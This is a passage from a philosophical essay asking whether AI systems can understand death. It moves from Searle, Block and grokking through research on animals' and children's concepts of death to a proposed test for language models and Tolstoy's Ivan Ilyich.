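The comparison is about how many ideas a mind produces, so someone could accept it and still ask whether the ideas mean anything to the machine. Turing also thought the problem was mainly one of programming rather than computing power. He doubted that a machine would need more than $10^9$ binary digits of storage to do well in his imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He thought it probably wouldn't need to be any faster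 than the machines of 1950, whose parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He estimated that sixty people working at his own pace, a thousand digits of program a day, could write the program in fifty years (roughly $10^9$ digits in total). Since that seemed slow, he proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

### More of the same symbols

John Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, argued that computation alone produces no understanding, so more computing power wouldn't help. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who can't read Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. If a gymnasium full of people replaced him, each doing the work of one brain cell, still nobody would know what the symbols mean. One man, given enough time, could compute step by step anything the people in the gym compute together. Searle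 concluded that if the computation doesn't make the man understand Chinese, it doesn't make the gym understand it either. He allowed that a huge system might have mental features that its parts lack, as a brain does, but held that these wouldn't come from what it computed.

In *Could a Machine Think?*, published in the same issue of *Scientific American*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) objected that a gym is far too small. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ nerve cells with about $10^3$ connections each, so a simulation with one person per connection would need at least $10^{14}$ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands thought that if anybody could assemble such a crowd and model the brain faithfully, the natural assumption would be that it was a large, slow brain and could think. As in the systems reply, it wouldn't matter that nobody in the crowd understood Chinese.

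That weakens the intuition about the gym, but it doesn't answer Searle's point that one patient man could do the same computation. For that the Churchlands had a different argument, directed at his premise that form by itself does not suffice for content. They built a parallel argument about light:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves do not suffice for luminance.

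The Churchlands imagine a critic arguing that electricity and magnetism do not suffice for light, soon after James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic supports the premise that forces alone do not suffice for luminance with an experiment. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be lit, but it stays pitch-dark. If Maxwell protests that the man is moving the magnet too slowly, the critic replies that speed is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything that Maxwell says light is.

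We know that Maxwell was right. A wave's length is the speed of light divided by the number of waves per second, so if the man completes one movement a second, the waves from his magnet are about 300,000 kilometres long, most of the distance to the Moon. Green light has about $5.5 \times 10^{14}$ waves a second, each roughly half a thousandth of a millimetre long, and human eyes respond only to lengths near that. The Churchlands say the man's movements are too slow by a factor of $10^{15}$. Maxwell could truthfully say that the room is full of light too feeble to see, though people in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

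The analogy shows that a premise can seem obvious, even with a vivid experiment behind it, and still be false. So Searle can't establish that form doesn't suffice for content by pointing out that nobody notices any understanding in the room. But the analogy doesn't show that his premise is false, since nobody has a theory of how formal operations make meaning that is comparable to Maxwell's theory of how moving forces make light.

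The analogy also gives only limited support to the idea that enough quantity brings a change of kind. The waves from the magnet are already the same kind of thing as green light, but the human eye can't see them. If the parallel were strict, the Chinese room would already understand a little Chinese, too faintly for us to detect. The Churchlands instead agree with Searle that the room understands nothing, and they didn't expect more speed to fix the shortcomings of the programs of their day. Signals travelled about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet programs took far longer to recognise objects than eyes and brains do. Giving a program more facts also made it harder to find the relevant one in time. The Churchlands saw more promise in a different organisation, with many simple units working at once.

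Searle answered that the two cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that physicists can study, while zeros and ones, taken as symbols, have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. The hardware does have physical powers. Searle's computers gave off heat and a humming noise, and he saw no logical reason why one couldn't also give off consciousness. But that consciousness would come from the material, and he was attacking the view that the material doesn't matter. He added that the man in the room could treat the Chinese characters as chess moves, while someone looking in through the window could read them as stock-market predictions.

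The chess example does seem to show that what symbols are about depends on more than their form. But Searle's choice between abstract symbols and the physics of the hardware leaves out causal organisation. A running program is a physical process with a causal organisation that machines made of different materials can share. When the triage program's record of a patient's kidney function changes, her score changes, and the staff may connect someone else as a result. A functionalist can hold that understanding consists in some such organisation. Nobody has shown that this is true, but research could provide evidence for or against it, which Searle denied.

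### A table of every conversation

Memory is perhaps the simplest kind of power to add, and Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* works out what unlimited memory could do. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because there are finitely many words. In Block's example, a very large team picks out and records all the conversations in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. The questioner then types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

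Such a machine would talk sensibly for an hour about anything, including what it is like to lose one's mother. Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any wit in its answers came from the team. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of his games is no evidence of his own intelligence, because the grandmasters chose the moves.

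Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent. This objection has some appeal, since a machine whose remarks were all fixed in advance couldn't tell the daughter anything about what happened last night. Block replied to a similar worry that someone cut off from all news, like Robinson Crusoe, can still be intelligent.

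How big would the table have to be? Take just one remark of twenty words, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for each word, which gives

$$10{,}000^{20} = (10^4)^{20} = 10^{80}$$

possible inputs, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe on the usual rough estimates. Most of these are gibberish. Block mentions an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that about $10^{30}$ twenty-word strings are grammatical, and supposes (arbitrarily, as he says) that $10^{15}$ of those make sense. But an hour's conversation takes perhaps 100 sentences, so there would be $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ conversations. The team could save space with a branching tree that holds a single reply to each thing the questioner might say. If the questioner supplies half of the sentences, the tree still has $(10^{15})^{50} = 10^{750}$ branches.

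In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a Turing test a memorizing machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. In a short summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he concludes that it would last no more than a few seconds, because of limits on how much information space and time can hold and transmit.

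Block had already replied that his machine only needed to be logically possible. He was attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible answers, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Shieber's result is compatible with Block's argument because it concerns evidence. If no table in our universe can keep up a conversation for a minute, then a machine that does is not working from a table.

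The same arithmetic limits how a capable machine can work. Turing mentioned estimates of the brain's storage that went up to $10^{15}$ binary digits. Even if a stored answer took only one digit, that much storage would cover one in $10^{65}$ of the possible twenty-word inputs. A machine that answers well whatever anyone types therefore has to produce nearly all of its answers from something far smaller than a list of them. It has to compress, and it can do this only by using regularities that connect one case with another. A program that ranks new patients well also needs something like a rule, because twenty readings with ten levels each allow $10^{20}$ different records, and no hospital has seen more than a tiny fraction of them.

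One could then define intelligence as giving sensible answers without needing a table that grows exponentially. Block replied that this definition concedes his point, because it adds a condition on what goes on inside the machine. That seems right, so someone who holds an ability-based account of understanding but wants to exclude the table has moved some way towards a model-based account.

However, compression isn't enough for understanding. A program that compresses a hospital's files for storage exploits regularities in the text without representing how kidneys affect lungs. A program can also use the wrong regularities. The chat model that favoured some invented patients over others based on their race and status had presumably picked up patterns in what people write.

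The idea that compression amounts to experience is even less plausible. Compression is a measure of how small a system is relative to the range of cases it can handle. A program that shrinks X-ray images does well on this measure, but no one suspects that it feels anything. A newborn baby can be in pain even though it has presumably compressed very little of the world.

### From memorising to a rule

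A finite machine has to compress to do well, but training won't necessarily find a good way to do so. The clearest case in which it did is grokking, where a model that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to succeed on new ones late in training. Beckmann and Queloz report that a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

The network that adds numbers on a 113-hour clock can be given $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ different sums. A full table needs an entry for each one, and a partial table doesn't provide the missing answers. The method based on angles fits in a few lines and works for every sum. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2024 study by DeMoss and colleagues, who measured the complexity of networks as they grokked and found that it typically fell at the transition. The network seems to replace its memorised examples with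 something shorter.

This is better evidence than the atomic pile for the claim that quantity can bring a change of kind. The network's size and the examples stayed the same, and more training alone turned something like a table into something like a rule. But the change was less abrupt than it looked. Nanda and colleagues followed the network through training and found that the method based on angles developed gradually while performance on new sums was still poor. The penalty on large weights in their training procedure later removed the memorised answers, which were no longer necessary, and the score on new sums then jumped.

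Clock arithmetic is an exceptionally tidy subject, but there is some sign of the same pattern in language models. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large datasets and reported that the models memorised until their capacity was full, then memorised less and began to generalise. This is roughly what one would expect if running out of room forces a model to compress. Generalisation does not completely replace memorisation, since language models still reproduce some passages word for word.

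More computing power doesn't guarantee understanding. A network might never find the rule, or there might be no simple rule to find. What people say to the bereaved, for example, may not follow a short formula.

### Sudden gains in ability

In 1637 René Descartes wrote that a machine might utter words but could never reply to the sense of whatever anyone said in its presence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that Descartes was thinking of the clockwork of his time. Ten thousand tiny gears would plainly not be enough for such replies, and Descartes could not have taken seriously the idea of a million gears spinning millions of times a second.

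Descartes has turned out to be wrong about what machines can do. In a survey published in 2026, Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, and that the leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. They date the first widely recognised large language model, GPT-3, to 2020, so most of this progress took about six years. It suggests that people are poor judges of what many simple parts can do together, but it doesn't refute Searle, who stipulated from the start that the Chinese room's answers were perfect.

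Some of the progress looked sudden. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models had and smaller ones lacked, with little sign of them in models of intermediate size. If so, language models might have a critical size after all.

The main objection is that the jumps may come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose the triage program's letter to the daughter contains ten facts, and the letter counts as correct only if all ten are. If the program gets each fact right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a letter with $L$ facts is correct with probability

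$$p^L$$

If errors are independent, then as a program's accuracy on single facts improves steadily from 80 to 95 percent, the share of its letters with all ten facts right rises from about 11 percent ($0.80^{10} \approx 0.11$) to about 60 percent ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported cases of emergence come from all-or-nothing scoring like this, and that the same models improve smoothly on measures that give partial credit.

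The curve gets steeper as $p$ rises. Near 0.80, an extra percentage point on single facts adds about 1.3 points to the score for whole letters, and near 0.95 it adds about 6. But no value of $p$ is a threshold like the point where $k$ reaches 1 in a pile, so a jump in a score need not come from anything like a pile going critical.

The objection has limits. For some purposes the whole answer has to be right, and a letter with one false statement about how her mother died would not comfort the daughter. Also, neither a smooth nor a sudden rise in scores shows whether something new has developed inside a model. In the clock network, the internal change was gradual even though the score rose suddenly. A model could also learn a hundred separate tricks, each of them suddenly, while its average score rose smoothly. Researchers have to examine the processing itself to find out whether it has changed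 in kind.

Millière and Buckner describe another sense of emergence, in which a model acquires abilities as a by-product of learning to predict text. People dispute this sense too, because researchers can often trace an ability back to the training texts. It is not so surprising that a model trained on thousands of chess games produces plausible moves, nor, by the same reasoning, that a model writes well about death when its training texts include a great deal about it.

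This makes rising scores harder to interpret. Sceptics hold that language models do well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases further away. If a developer uses extra computing power to train a model on more text, more cases will be close to a training example, and scores can rise even if the model is no better at dealing with anything really new. Researchers can address this problem by controlling what a model is trained on. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which every verb stood directly next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in sentences where many words came between the two, which the training text had never included. Such a test would be hard to run for death, because someone would have to remove all mention of dying from the training text.

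### What more power could supply

If understanding consists of abilities, more computing power could produce it, and to some extent already has. But more computing doesn't improve every score. When language models chose between two patients, extended thinking, if anything, moved their choices further from most people's.

On a model-based account of understanding, the effect of more computing power depends on how it is used. Faster chips would not give understanding to a program that looks up its answers in a table, because they don't change the table. More training can replace the table with a representation of how things depend on one another, as it did in the clock network. A triage program could in principle learn to represent how failing kidneys affect the lungs, but it might instead learn a shortcut that works for most patients.

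If understanding also requires the right causal history, no amount of computing power can supply that history, because a program's speed doesn't affect where its records came from. Monitors at more bedsides would help, and perhaps so would more diaries from people who had sat with the dying, but these add contact with the world rather than computing power.

Experience is the hardest case. If functionalism is true, the right organisation is enough to produce feeling, and power matters indirectly because that organisation may be too large for a small machine. But more calculations alone wouldn't bring a data centre any closer to feeling grief. They would have to be organised in the right way, and nobody knows what that would take. On biological views of mind, which tie experience to living bodies, even the right organisation wouldn't be enough.

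## What it takes to have the concepts of life and death

A dead ant gives off oleic acid, and other ants respond to the chemical by carrying the body out of the nest. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, ants removed anything sprayed with oleic acid, including live ants. A live ant moves while another ant carries it away, but the carrier doesn't conclude from this that the ant is alive. Similarly, rats bury anything that smells of two chemicals that decaying rats give off, even an anaesthetised rat or a piece of wood.

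This usually works, since few live ants smell of oleic acid. But in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, the philosopher Susana Monsó (2019) uses the ants to show that an animal can pick out the dead without understanding that they are dead. She calls this discrimination, which is only the ability to tell things that have a property from things that don't. Classification is treating something *as* dead, which takes some grasp of what being dead means.

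The ants' discrimination is rigid, because one cue always triggers one response. An animal that classifies can reach the same judgement from different cues, respond to one cue in different ways, or ignore the cue. It can also make mistakes and correct them. A doctor who takes a patient for dead and then sees the patient's chest rise can realise her mistake and check more carefully next time. The ant isn't mistaken in this sense, because it wasn't trying to follow any rule about the dead.

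Accuracy therefore matters less than one might expect. Suppose a hospital program closes a patient's record whenever the heart monitor has shown a flat line for ten minutes. It would nearly always be right, but it would also close the record of a patient whose electrode had come loose. Making it check the breathing sensor too would improve its accuracy without giving it any idea of what it was checking for. Someone who occasionally mistakes a coma for death may still have the concept of death, though Monsó thinks someone who was wrong every time would not.

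### Seven components, of which two are essential

Psychologists who study children divide the scientific concept of death into parts. Monsó takes seven of them from a review by Virginia Slaughter:

- **Non-functionality:** death ends all bodily and mental functions.
- **Irreversibility:** the dead can't come back to life.
- **Universality:** all living things die, and only living things do.
- **Personal mortality:** death will also happen to oneself.
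- **Inevitability:** every living thing must die eventually.
- **Causality:** death results from a breakdown of bodily functions.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody can know the exact time of a death in advance.

Monsó doesn't think that a creature either has all of this or has no concept of death. Children take about ten years on average to master the whole concept, and people credit them with some understanding long before that. She therefore looks for the least that would still count. On her definition, a creature has a minimal concept of death if it classifies some dead individuals as dead with some reliability, where a dead being is one that

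1. the creature expects to have the functions typical of living beings,
2. lacks those functions, and
3. cannot recover them.

Monsó includes the expectation because a stone also lacks the functions of living beings but isn't dead. So a creature needs some concept of life before it can have a concept of death. Monsó requires only that the creature implicitly expect another being to move, call and eat as others of its kind do.

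The other two conditions are non-functionality and irreversibility, both in weaker forms than the scientific ones. A Christian who believes that the mind survives death can discuss a death with an atheist, and neither doubts that the other knows what death is. But someone who thought that the dead keep *all* their functions would be confused. Which functions count depends on what the creature knows about the living, so a monkey that doesn't know about digestion needn't understand that it has stopped. Belief in reincarnation is compatible with irreversibility because the new life is in a different body. But an animal that expects a motionless companion to get up at any moment has something closer to a concept of sleep.

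Monsó drops the remaining five because a creature could lack any of them and still understand what had happened to an individual that died. Someone can know what arthritis is without knowing what causes it, and she thinks the same is true of death. Unpredictability isn't necessary either, since a person executed by guillotine dies at a quite predictable time. Universality, inevitability and personal mortality are related, and she argues that "Smith died" would mean the same even if some people were never going to die.

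### Is the minimal concept too thin?

In *Death is common, so is understanding it* (2020), Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró discuss an objection from the psychologists Brosnan and Vonk, who hold that one can watch an animal die and look at its remains but can't perceive death itself. Death, on their view, is a theoretical idea, so only a creature that can reason about unobservable things could grasp it. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró reply that this is true of death as the fate that awaits everyone, but that a particular death can be observed. A monkey can learn from experience how other monkeys behave and notice that a dead one isn't behaving that way. If it has come across enough bodies, it can also learn that the condition lasts.

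This reply works better for the loss of functions than for irreversibility. A monkey can learn from earlier bodies that the dead don't get up, but irreversibility, as defined, means that they can't. Monsó could answer that a firm expectation is enough for a minimal concept. Much of people's own confidence on this point does come from never having seen an exception. But the difference would matter in an unfamiliar case, such as when a lifeguard restarts a swimmer's stopped heart. Someone who knows what hearts do can see why this was possible and why it wouldn't be a week later, but a creature that has learned only that still, cold bodies stay that way can't see either.

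That is one reason to restore causality as a requirement. Several researchers who study how animals react to death treat causality and universality as basic components, although Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró object that these researchers give no real argument for doing so and seem to have taken the list from child psychology. Requiring the full versions would also be too demanding, since few people other than pathologists know precisely how a body fails, and biologists disagree about what counts as alive. In a weaker version, an animal would only have to connect Jones's death with a leopard and realise that the leopard could kill others too. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró think that many animals could do this, and that animals' actual concepts of death may often include it. They still deny that it is necessary, since a creature that believed death happened to some individuals at random could understand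 what had happened to one of them.

This seems right as an account of the bare minimum, but it leaves out most of what the doctor in the triage case knows. Her decision depends on what is killing each patient and whether a ventilator would prevent the death.

The definition's concept of life also raises a difficulty. Suppose the ventilator breaks beyond repair, so that it will never again do what the staff expected it to do. The woman is dead and the ventilator only broken because the functions she lost were those of a living being. If a creature's concept of life is just an expectation that a thing will behave as its kind usually does, it is unclear why the ventilator doesn't count as dead too. Small children have a similar difficulty with the concept of life.

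### How children's idea of death changes

Very young children tend to think of death as reversible, like illness or sleep. Preschoolers often say that a dead person has gone away or is living somewhere else, such as under the ground. They may already grasp that the person won't return, but they don't yet understand death as the failure of a body. Children can therefore understand that death is irreversible some years before they understand what causes it.

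Their idea of life is different too. *Theories of Development* (Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev, 2015) reviews research, begun by Jean Piaget in the 1920s, in which many preschoolers say that being alive means moving or being active. They often call the sun and the wind alive, but not plants. When Carey's daughter Eliza was three, she said it was funny that statues are not alive but you can still see them. She said her grandfather was dead, and that was sad because they would never see him again. Carey explained that statues and tables were never alive and so can't die. Eliza thought about this and agreed that it was funny, because tables and chairs are not alive and we can still see them.

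In Carey's view, Eliza hadn't yet separated being dead from being inanimate. She thought of both her grandfather and the furniture as "not alive," so she found it odd that he had disappeared and the furniture had not.

It seems fair to credit Eliza with at least the beginnings of the minimal concept of death. Monsó says that a creature with no concept of life couldn't tell the dead from the inanimate, and Eliza didn't distinguish them in words. But she was sad about her grandfather and not about the chairs, presumably because she had expected to go on seeing him and knew that she wouldn't. A test that used only her answers to questions would have missed this evidence.

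Children later acquire a theory called vitalist biology. In this theory, air, food and water carry some vital energy or substance into the body, and the organs pass it around, which keeps the body alive and growing. The body dies when this system breaks down. The theory connects life, death and the organs in roughly the right way, though it is not modern biochemistry, and it groups animals and plants together as living things.

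Carey and colleagues say that some children begin to build this theory at four or five, and that it first emerges on average at six or seven. *Vitalistic causality in young children's naive biology* (2004), a review, suggests an earlier start, because it reports that most preschoolers tend to choose vitalist explanations as the most plausible. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement, since picking a good explanation from a list is easier than producing one in an interview.

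Researchers also disagree about what sort of change this is. On the accretionist view, which Frank Keil and Ken Springer have defended, children have the basic concepts from early on and mainly add facts to them. Carey thinks some of the concepts themselves are new. A child who hears that gold is the element with atomic number 79 can repeat the sentence, but she doesn't share the chemist's belief, because she has no concept of an element or an atomic number. Similarly, Eliza could have learned to say "plants are alive" long before she could mean by it what her mother meant.

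### What it takes besides facts

If Carey is right, learning the theory should take something that learning facts doesn't. Tardiff, Bascandziev and colleagues (2020), in *Specifying the domain-general resources that contribute to conceptual construction*, tested this with 83 children aged five and six. Each child did three interviews. One covered what it means to be alive and whether things such as the sun, a car, a lamp and a mountain are alive. Another covered death, with questions such as whether a dead person needs to eat or misses his friends. The third covered what the heart, lungs and other organs do and what would happen to a person without them.

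Children lost points on the death interview for saying that dead people still have bodily or mental functions, so scores could range from −9 to 8. The average was 1.65. Some children showed almost no sign of the vitalist theory in the interviews, while others could outline it.

The children also took tests of vocabulary and general knowledge (such as which animal quacks), of working memory, and of reasoning with visual patterns. Other tests measured how well they could hold back a first response and shift from one rule to another. In one, a child had to press the button on the same side as a heart but on the opposite side from a flower, with hearts and flowers mixed together. In another, the children named as many animals or foods as they could in a minute. This takes some unprompted shifting, since a child who runs out of pets has to think to move on to another group, such as jungle animals.

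Tardiff and colleagues then estimated how well each measure predicted a child's combined score on the three interviews when they held the others fixed. With every measure in standard deviations from the average, the result was

$$\hat{V} = 0.43K + 0.30F + 0.20S + 0.08A - 0.06W - 0.10R$$

$\hat{V}$ is the predicted score for vitalist biology, $K$ is factual knowledge and vocabulary, $F$ is the naming task, $S$ is shifting and inhibition on tasks like hearts and flowers, $A$ is age, $W$ is working memory and $R$ is pattern reasoning. A child one standard deviation above average in factual knowledge would score 0.43 standard deviations higher in vitalist biology, other things equal. Only the coefficients for $K$, $F$ and $S$ were statistically distinguishable from zero. Age and factual knowledge together accounted for 30 percent of the differences in children's scores, and adding $F$ and $S$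 accounted for another 11 percent.

Factual knowledge was therefore the best single predictor, which makes sense, since a child needs some facts about bodies to build a theory of the body. But even among children of the same age and with the same factual knowledge, those who did better on the life interview tended to do better on the death interview (a correlation of 0.35), and the same was true of the death and body parts interviews (0.34). Tardiff and colleagues take this as a sign that children acquire these concepts together, as parts of one theory. The correlation between the life and body parts interviews was weaker (0.14) and could have been due to chance.

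A study of this kind can't rule out that children with better self-control are just better at expressing what they know. Adults also have some trouble judging what is alive. When they have to answer quickly, even biology professors take longer to judge that a plant is alive than that a dog is, and they make more mistakes.

In a more informative training study from 2018, which Tardiff and colleagues describe, Bascandziev and colleagues taught children what several organs do without connecting this to life or death. The children improved on all three interviews, including the one about death. Those with better shifting and inhibition gained more, while vocabulary made no detectable difference. When children were taught isolated facts about animals, vocabulary predicted how much they learned, but shifting and inhibition did not. Slaughter and colleagues had earlier found that lessons about organs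 improved children's answers about death as much as their answers about the body.

This is fairly good evidence that what a child understands about bodies affects what she understands about death. But most of it comes from Carey's own group and its collaborators, and the 83 children were mainly from middle-class families near Harvard and scored above average on the standard tests.

### Facts without the theory

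Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*, examined whether someone could learn the facts without ever building the theory. They tested ten people, aged 10 to 32, with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually causes mild to moderate intellectual disability but leaves people with a relatively large vocabulary and, often, a lot of general knowledge. The ten had, on average, the vocabulary of an eleven-year-old. Johnson and Carey compared them with ten children who had similar vocabularies and with nine six-year-olds.

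The first of Johnson and Carey's two sets of tasks needed only concepts that preschoolers already have. Participants listed all the animals they could think of and said whether people, worms, computers and so on breathe or have hearts. They also learned that people have something inside them called an omentum, then said what else has one.

The second set of tasks required the later theory. It included interviews about life and death, questions about whether trees breathe or have babies, and a story in which surgery makes a raccoon look like a skunk. Kindergarteners tend to think the raccoon has become a skunk, and fourth graders don't. The set also included the omentum task, but this time participants learned that dogs have an omentum. In earlier work, four-year-olds who learned that people have an omentum inferred that dogs have one too about 75 percent of the time, but those who learned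 that dogs have one inferred that people do less than 20 percent of the time, because at that age they treat people as the standard example of an animal. Ten-year-olds make the inference equally often in both directions.

The people with Williams syndrome did as well as the older children on the first set, but about as well as the six-year-olds on the second. This suggests that learning about living things takes more than adding facts, because they had the factual knowledge of a ten-year-old without a ten-year-old's concepts.

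A 21-year-old woman in Johnson and Carey's paper, who had read several vampire novels, described a vampire as a man who climbs into ladies' bedrooms at night and sinks his teeth into their necks. Asked why vampires do this, she hesitated for a long time and said that they "must have an inordinate fondness for necks." Nothing she said contradicted the novels, but she didn't mention that vampires live on blood, that they kill, or that they are somewhere between alive and dead.

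The sample of ten people was small, and the matching may have been off. Purser, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *Definitions versus categorization*, found evidence that standard vocabulary tests overestimate how well people with Williams syndrome know the meanings of words. If they do, Johnson and Carey compared their participants with children who were too advanced. That might explain the low scores on the life and death tasks, but it should also have lowered scores on the animal tasks, where the participants kept up with the children. The result also concerns only what people say in interviews. Someone with Williams syndrome can miss a parent who has died, and none of these tasks measured that.

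Johnson and Carey knew that a participant could also do *well* for the wrong reason. One participant with Williams syndrome correctly judged that only animals and plants are alive. But 62 percent of the reasons she gave were about what the things are for, what they do, the fact that they exist, or something irrelevant, compared with 9 percent among matched children who had sorted the pictures equally well. When she talked about death, she never mentioned the body breaking down. She had almost certainly learned as a separate fact that people call plants and animals "alive". Johnson and Carey found this out only by comparing her answers across tasks.

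### A test for language models

A language model is trained on far more text about animals and death than any child has heard. It can presumably list the seven components, but the experiments on potemkin understanding showed that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept. The pattern in Williams syndrome also suggests that knowing many facts about living things doesn't guarantee having the theory that connects them. Language models may still have the theory, since they learn very differently from people with Williams syndrome, and the network trained on clock arithmetic did learn a rule from examples.

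Monsó suggests several signs that an animal has a concept of death. One is that members of its species react to corpses in varied ways, because inborn responses like the ants' tend to be uniform. Another is that animals treat corpses differently from sleeping companions. Monkey mothers, for instance, sometimes carry a dead infant in the mouth or by one hand, which they wouldn't do with a live one. Neither sign is strong evidence that a language model has the concept. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so their responses would vary with or without it. A model writing a story will also treat a dead character differently from a sleeping one, since it is unlikely to have the dead character do anything in the next chapter. Unlike a monkey, though, the model could simply be imitating human writers, who seldom have dead characters do things either.

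The children's interviews have a similar weakness. Bascandziev and colleagues published their questions and scoring rules in full, and many books explain that the sun isn't alive, so a model that answers perfectly may have learned only which things people call "alive", as the woman had.

A better test would use a creature nobody has written about. Suppose researchers give a model this description. Velks sit in tidal pools and close up when something touches them. A sac draws in sea water, and fine threads carry the water to the rest of the velk. When a pool dries out, the velks in it go cold and hard and stop closing, and they soften again once the threads bring them water. A torn sac heals when it gets wet, but broken threads never grow back.

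The researchers then describe three cold, hard, still objects: a velk with a torn sac and whole threads, a velk with a whole sac and broken threads, and a plaster copy from a museum shop. What will each do when the tide comes in, and which, if any, has died?

The velk with the torn sac should recover. The velk with broken threads is dead because it has permanently lost the ability to do what velks do. The plaster copy was never alive. Eliza might have had trouble with the copy, and an ant that judged by coldness would treat all three alike.

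In a second version, everything stays the same except the sentence about healing. Now broken threads grow back when they get wet, and a torn sac never heals. The answers for the two velks should change places. A model that relies on some association, for instance that broken things are more often dead than torn ones, will give the same answers in both versions and must get one of them wrong. Pure guessing would rarely succeed either. There are six ways to assign "will recover", "dead" and "never alive" to three objects, so the chance of getting both versions right is

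$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{36}$$

and the chance of doing it for four different invented creatures is $1/36^4$, or about one in 1.7 million.

Researchers could also check whether the model corrects itself. After it agrees that the velk with broken threads is dead, they could tell it that the velk has just closed around a shrimp. The model should then say that the threads weren't all broken or that the description was wrong, and it should change its related answers, such as whether the keeper should clear the velk out of the tank. An ant carrying away a nestmate it had treated as dead would keep carrying it despite such evidence.

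A capable model might still pass all this just by reasoning carefully from a description, which it could do equally well for a boiler with a tank and some pipes. The broken ventilator raised the same problem. So the researchers should also describe such a boiler, as far as possible in the same words, and then ask about things the descriptions leave out. For example, they could ask whether it was ever smaller than it is now and whether there could be young ones. Someone with the vitalist theory would expect velks, but not boilers, to grow and reproduce. Like the omentum task, this tests whether the concept of a living thing leads to new conclusions.

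Children and adults should take the same test, since a model's mistakes mean little if most people make them too. If Carey is right about how the concepts fit together, children who do well on the body parts interview should also do well with velks.

A high score would satisfy an ability-based account of understanding, at least for the minimal concept of death and some of causality. A model-based account would also require examining the language model's internals, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. Carey thinks that children often first store a word like "alive" as a placeholder, linked to other words but without the content that the theory will later give it. A language model's "dead" might be a similar placeholder, closely tied to "funeral" and "grave" and to little else. Researchers could look for the model's internal record that a particular velk is dead and change it to "dormant".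 If the model then predicted that the velk would soften when the tide came in, the record would function partly as a concept. If the model stopped using the word "dead" but still predicted that nothing would happen, the word would be only a placeholder.

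## Whether a being must be able to die to understand death

A language model could pass the velk test on a thousand computers at once, and someone could then delete all but one of the copies without losing anything the model knew. A child who passed the test would be a single child, and one day she would die. Many people suspect that this difference matters, and that something nothing can happen to couldn't really understand death, however well it answered. Heyns may have had a similar thought when he wrote that machines lack mortality as well as morality. Spelled out as an argument, it might go like this:

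1. To understand death fully is to grasp it as a loss.
2. Only a being with stakes can grasp loss.
3. Stakes require an existence that can fail.
4. Computers have no such existence.

Stakes are what a being itself stands to gain or lose by what happens. If the four premises are true, no computer can fully understand death. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Few writers have defended all four premises together. The premises come from different people, some of whom would reject the others' premises.

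### Ivan Ilyich and Caius

In Leo Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* (1886), Ivan Ilyich, a judge in his forties, knows deep down that he is dying, but Tolstoy writes that he "simply did not and could not grasp it." He once learned from a logic textbook that Caius is a man, men are mortal, and therefore Caius is mortal. He has always thought this correct about Caius, who is man in the abstract, and he finds it quite right that Caius should die. But Ivan Ilyich was once little Vanya, who loved the smell of a striped leather ball and heard the silk of his mother's dress rustle, and it seems impossible to him that he should die too.

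Ivan Ilyich isn't missing a fact. The textbook rule is

$$\forall x\,(\text{Man}(x) \rightarrow \text{Mortal}(x))$$

and a very simple program can replace $x$ with any name. Given "Ivan Ilyich", it concludes at once that he is mortal. So the program easily draws the conclusion that he can't accept, yet nobody would say that it grasps his mortality better than he does.

Ivan Ilyich also knows that he is the one dying. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. Perry had been missing a piece of information that he could express only by saying "I". Ivan Ilyich has that kind of information, but he can't take in that everything that has been his, from the leather ball onwards, is about to end. This fits the premise that fully understanding death means grasping it as a loss.

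Later the thought of his own death takes hold of Ivan Ilich. He goes back to work to escape it, but in the middle of a court sitting the pain starts again, and something Tolstoy calls *It* comes and stands in front of him. (According to the notes in the University of Minnesota's *The Russian and English texts of “The Death of Ivan Ilich”*, the pronoun now refers to death rather than the pain.) *It* only makes him look at it. His colleagues notice only that a brilliant judge is getting confused and making mistakes. Grasping his own death therefore made him worse at his job, and a triage doctor in the same state might well rank patients less accurately than a spreadsheet.

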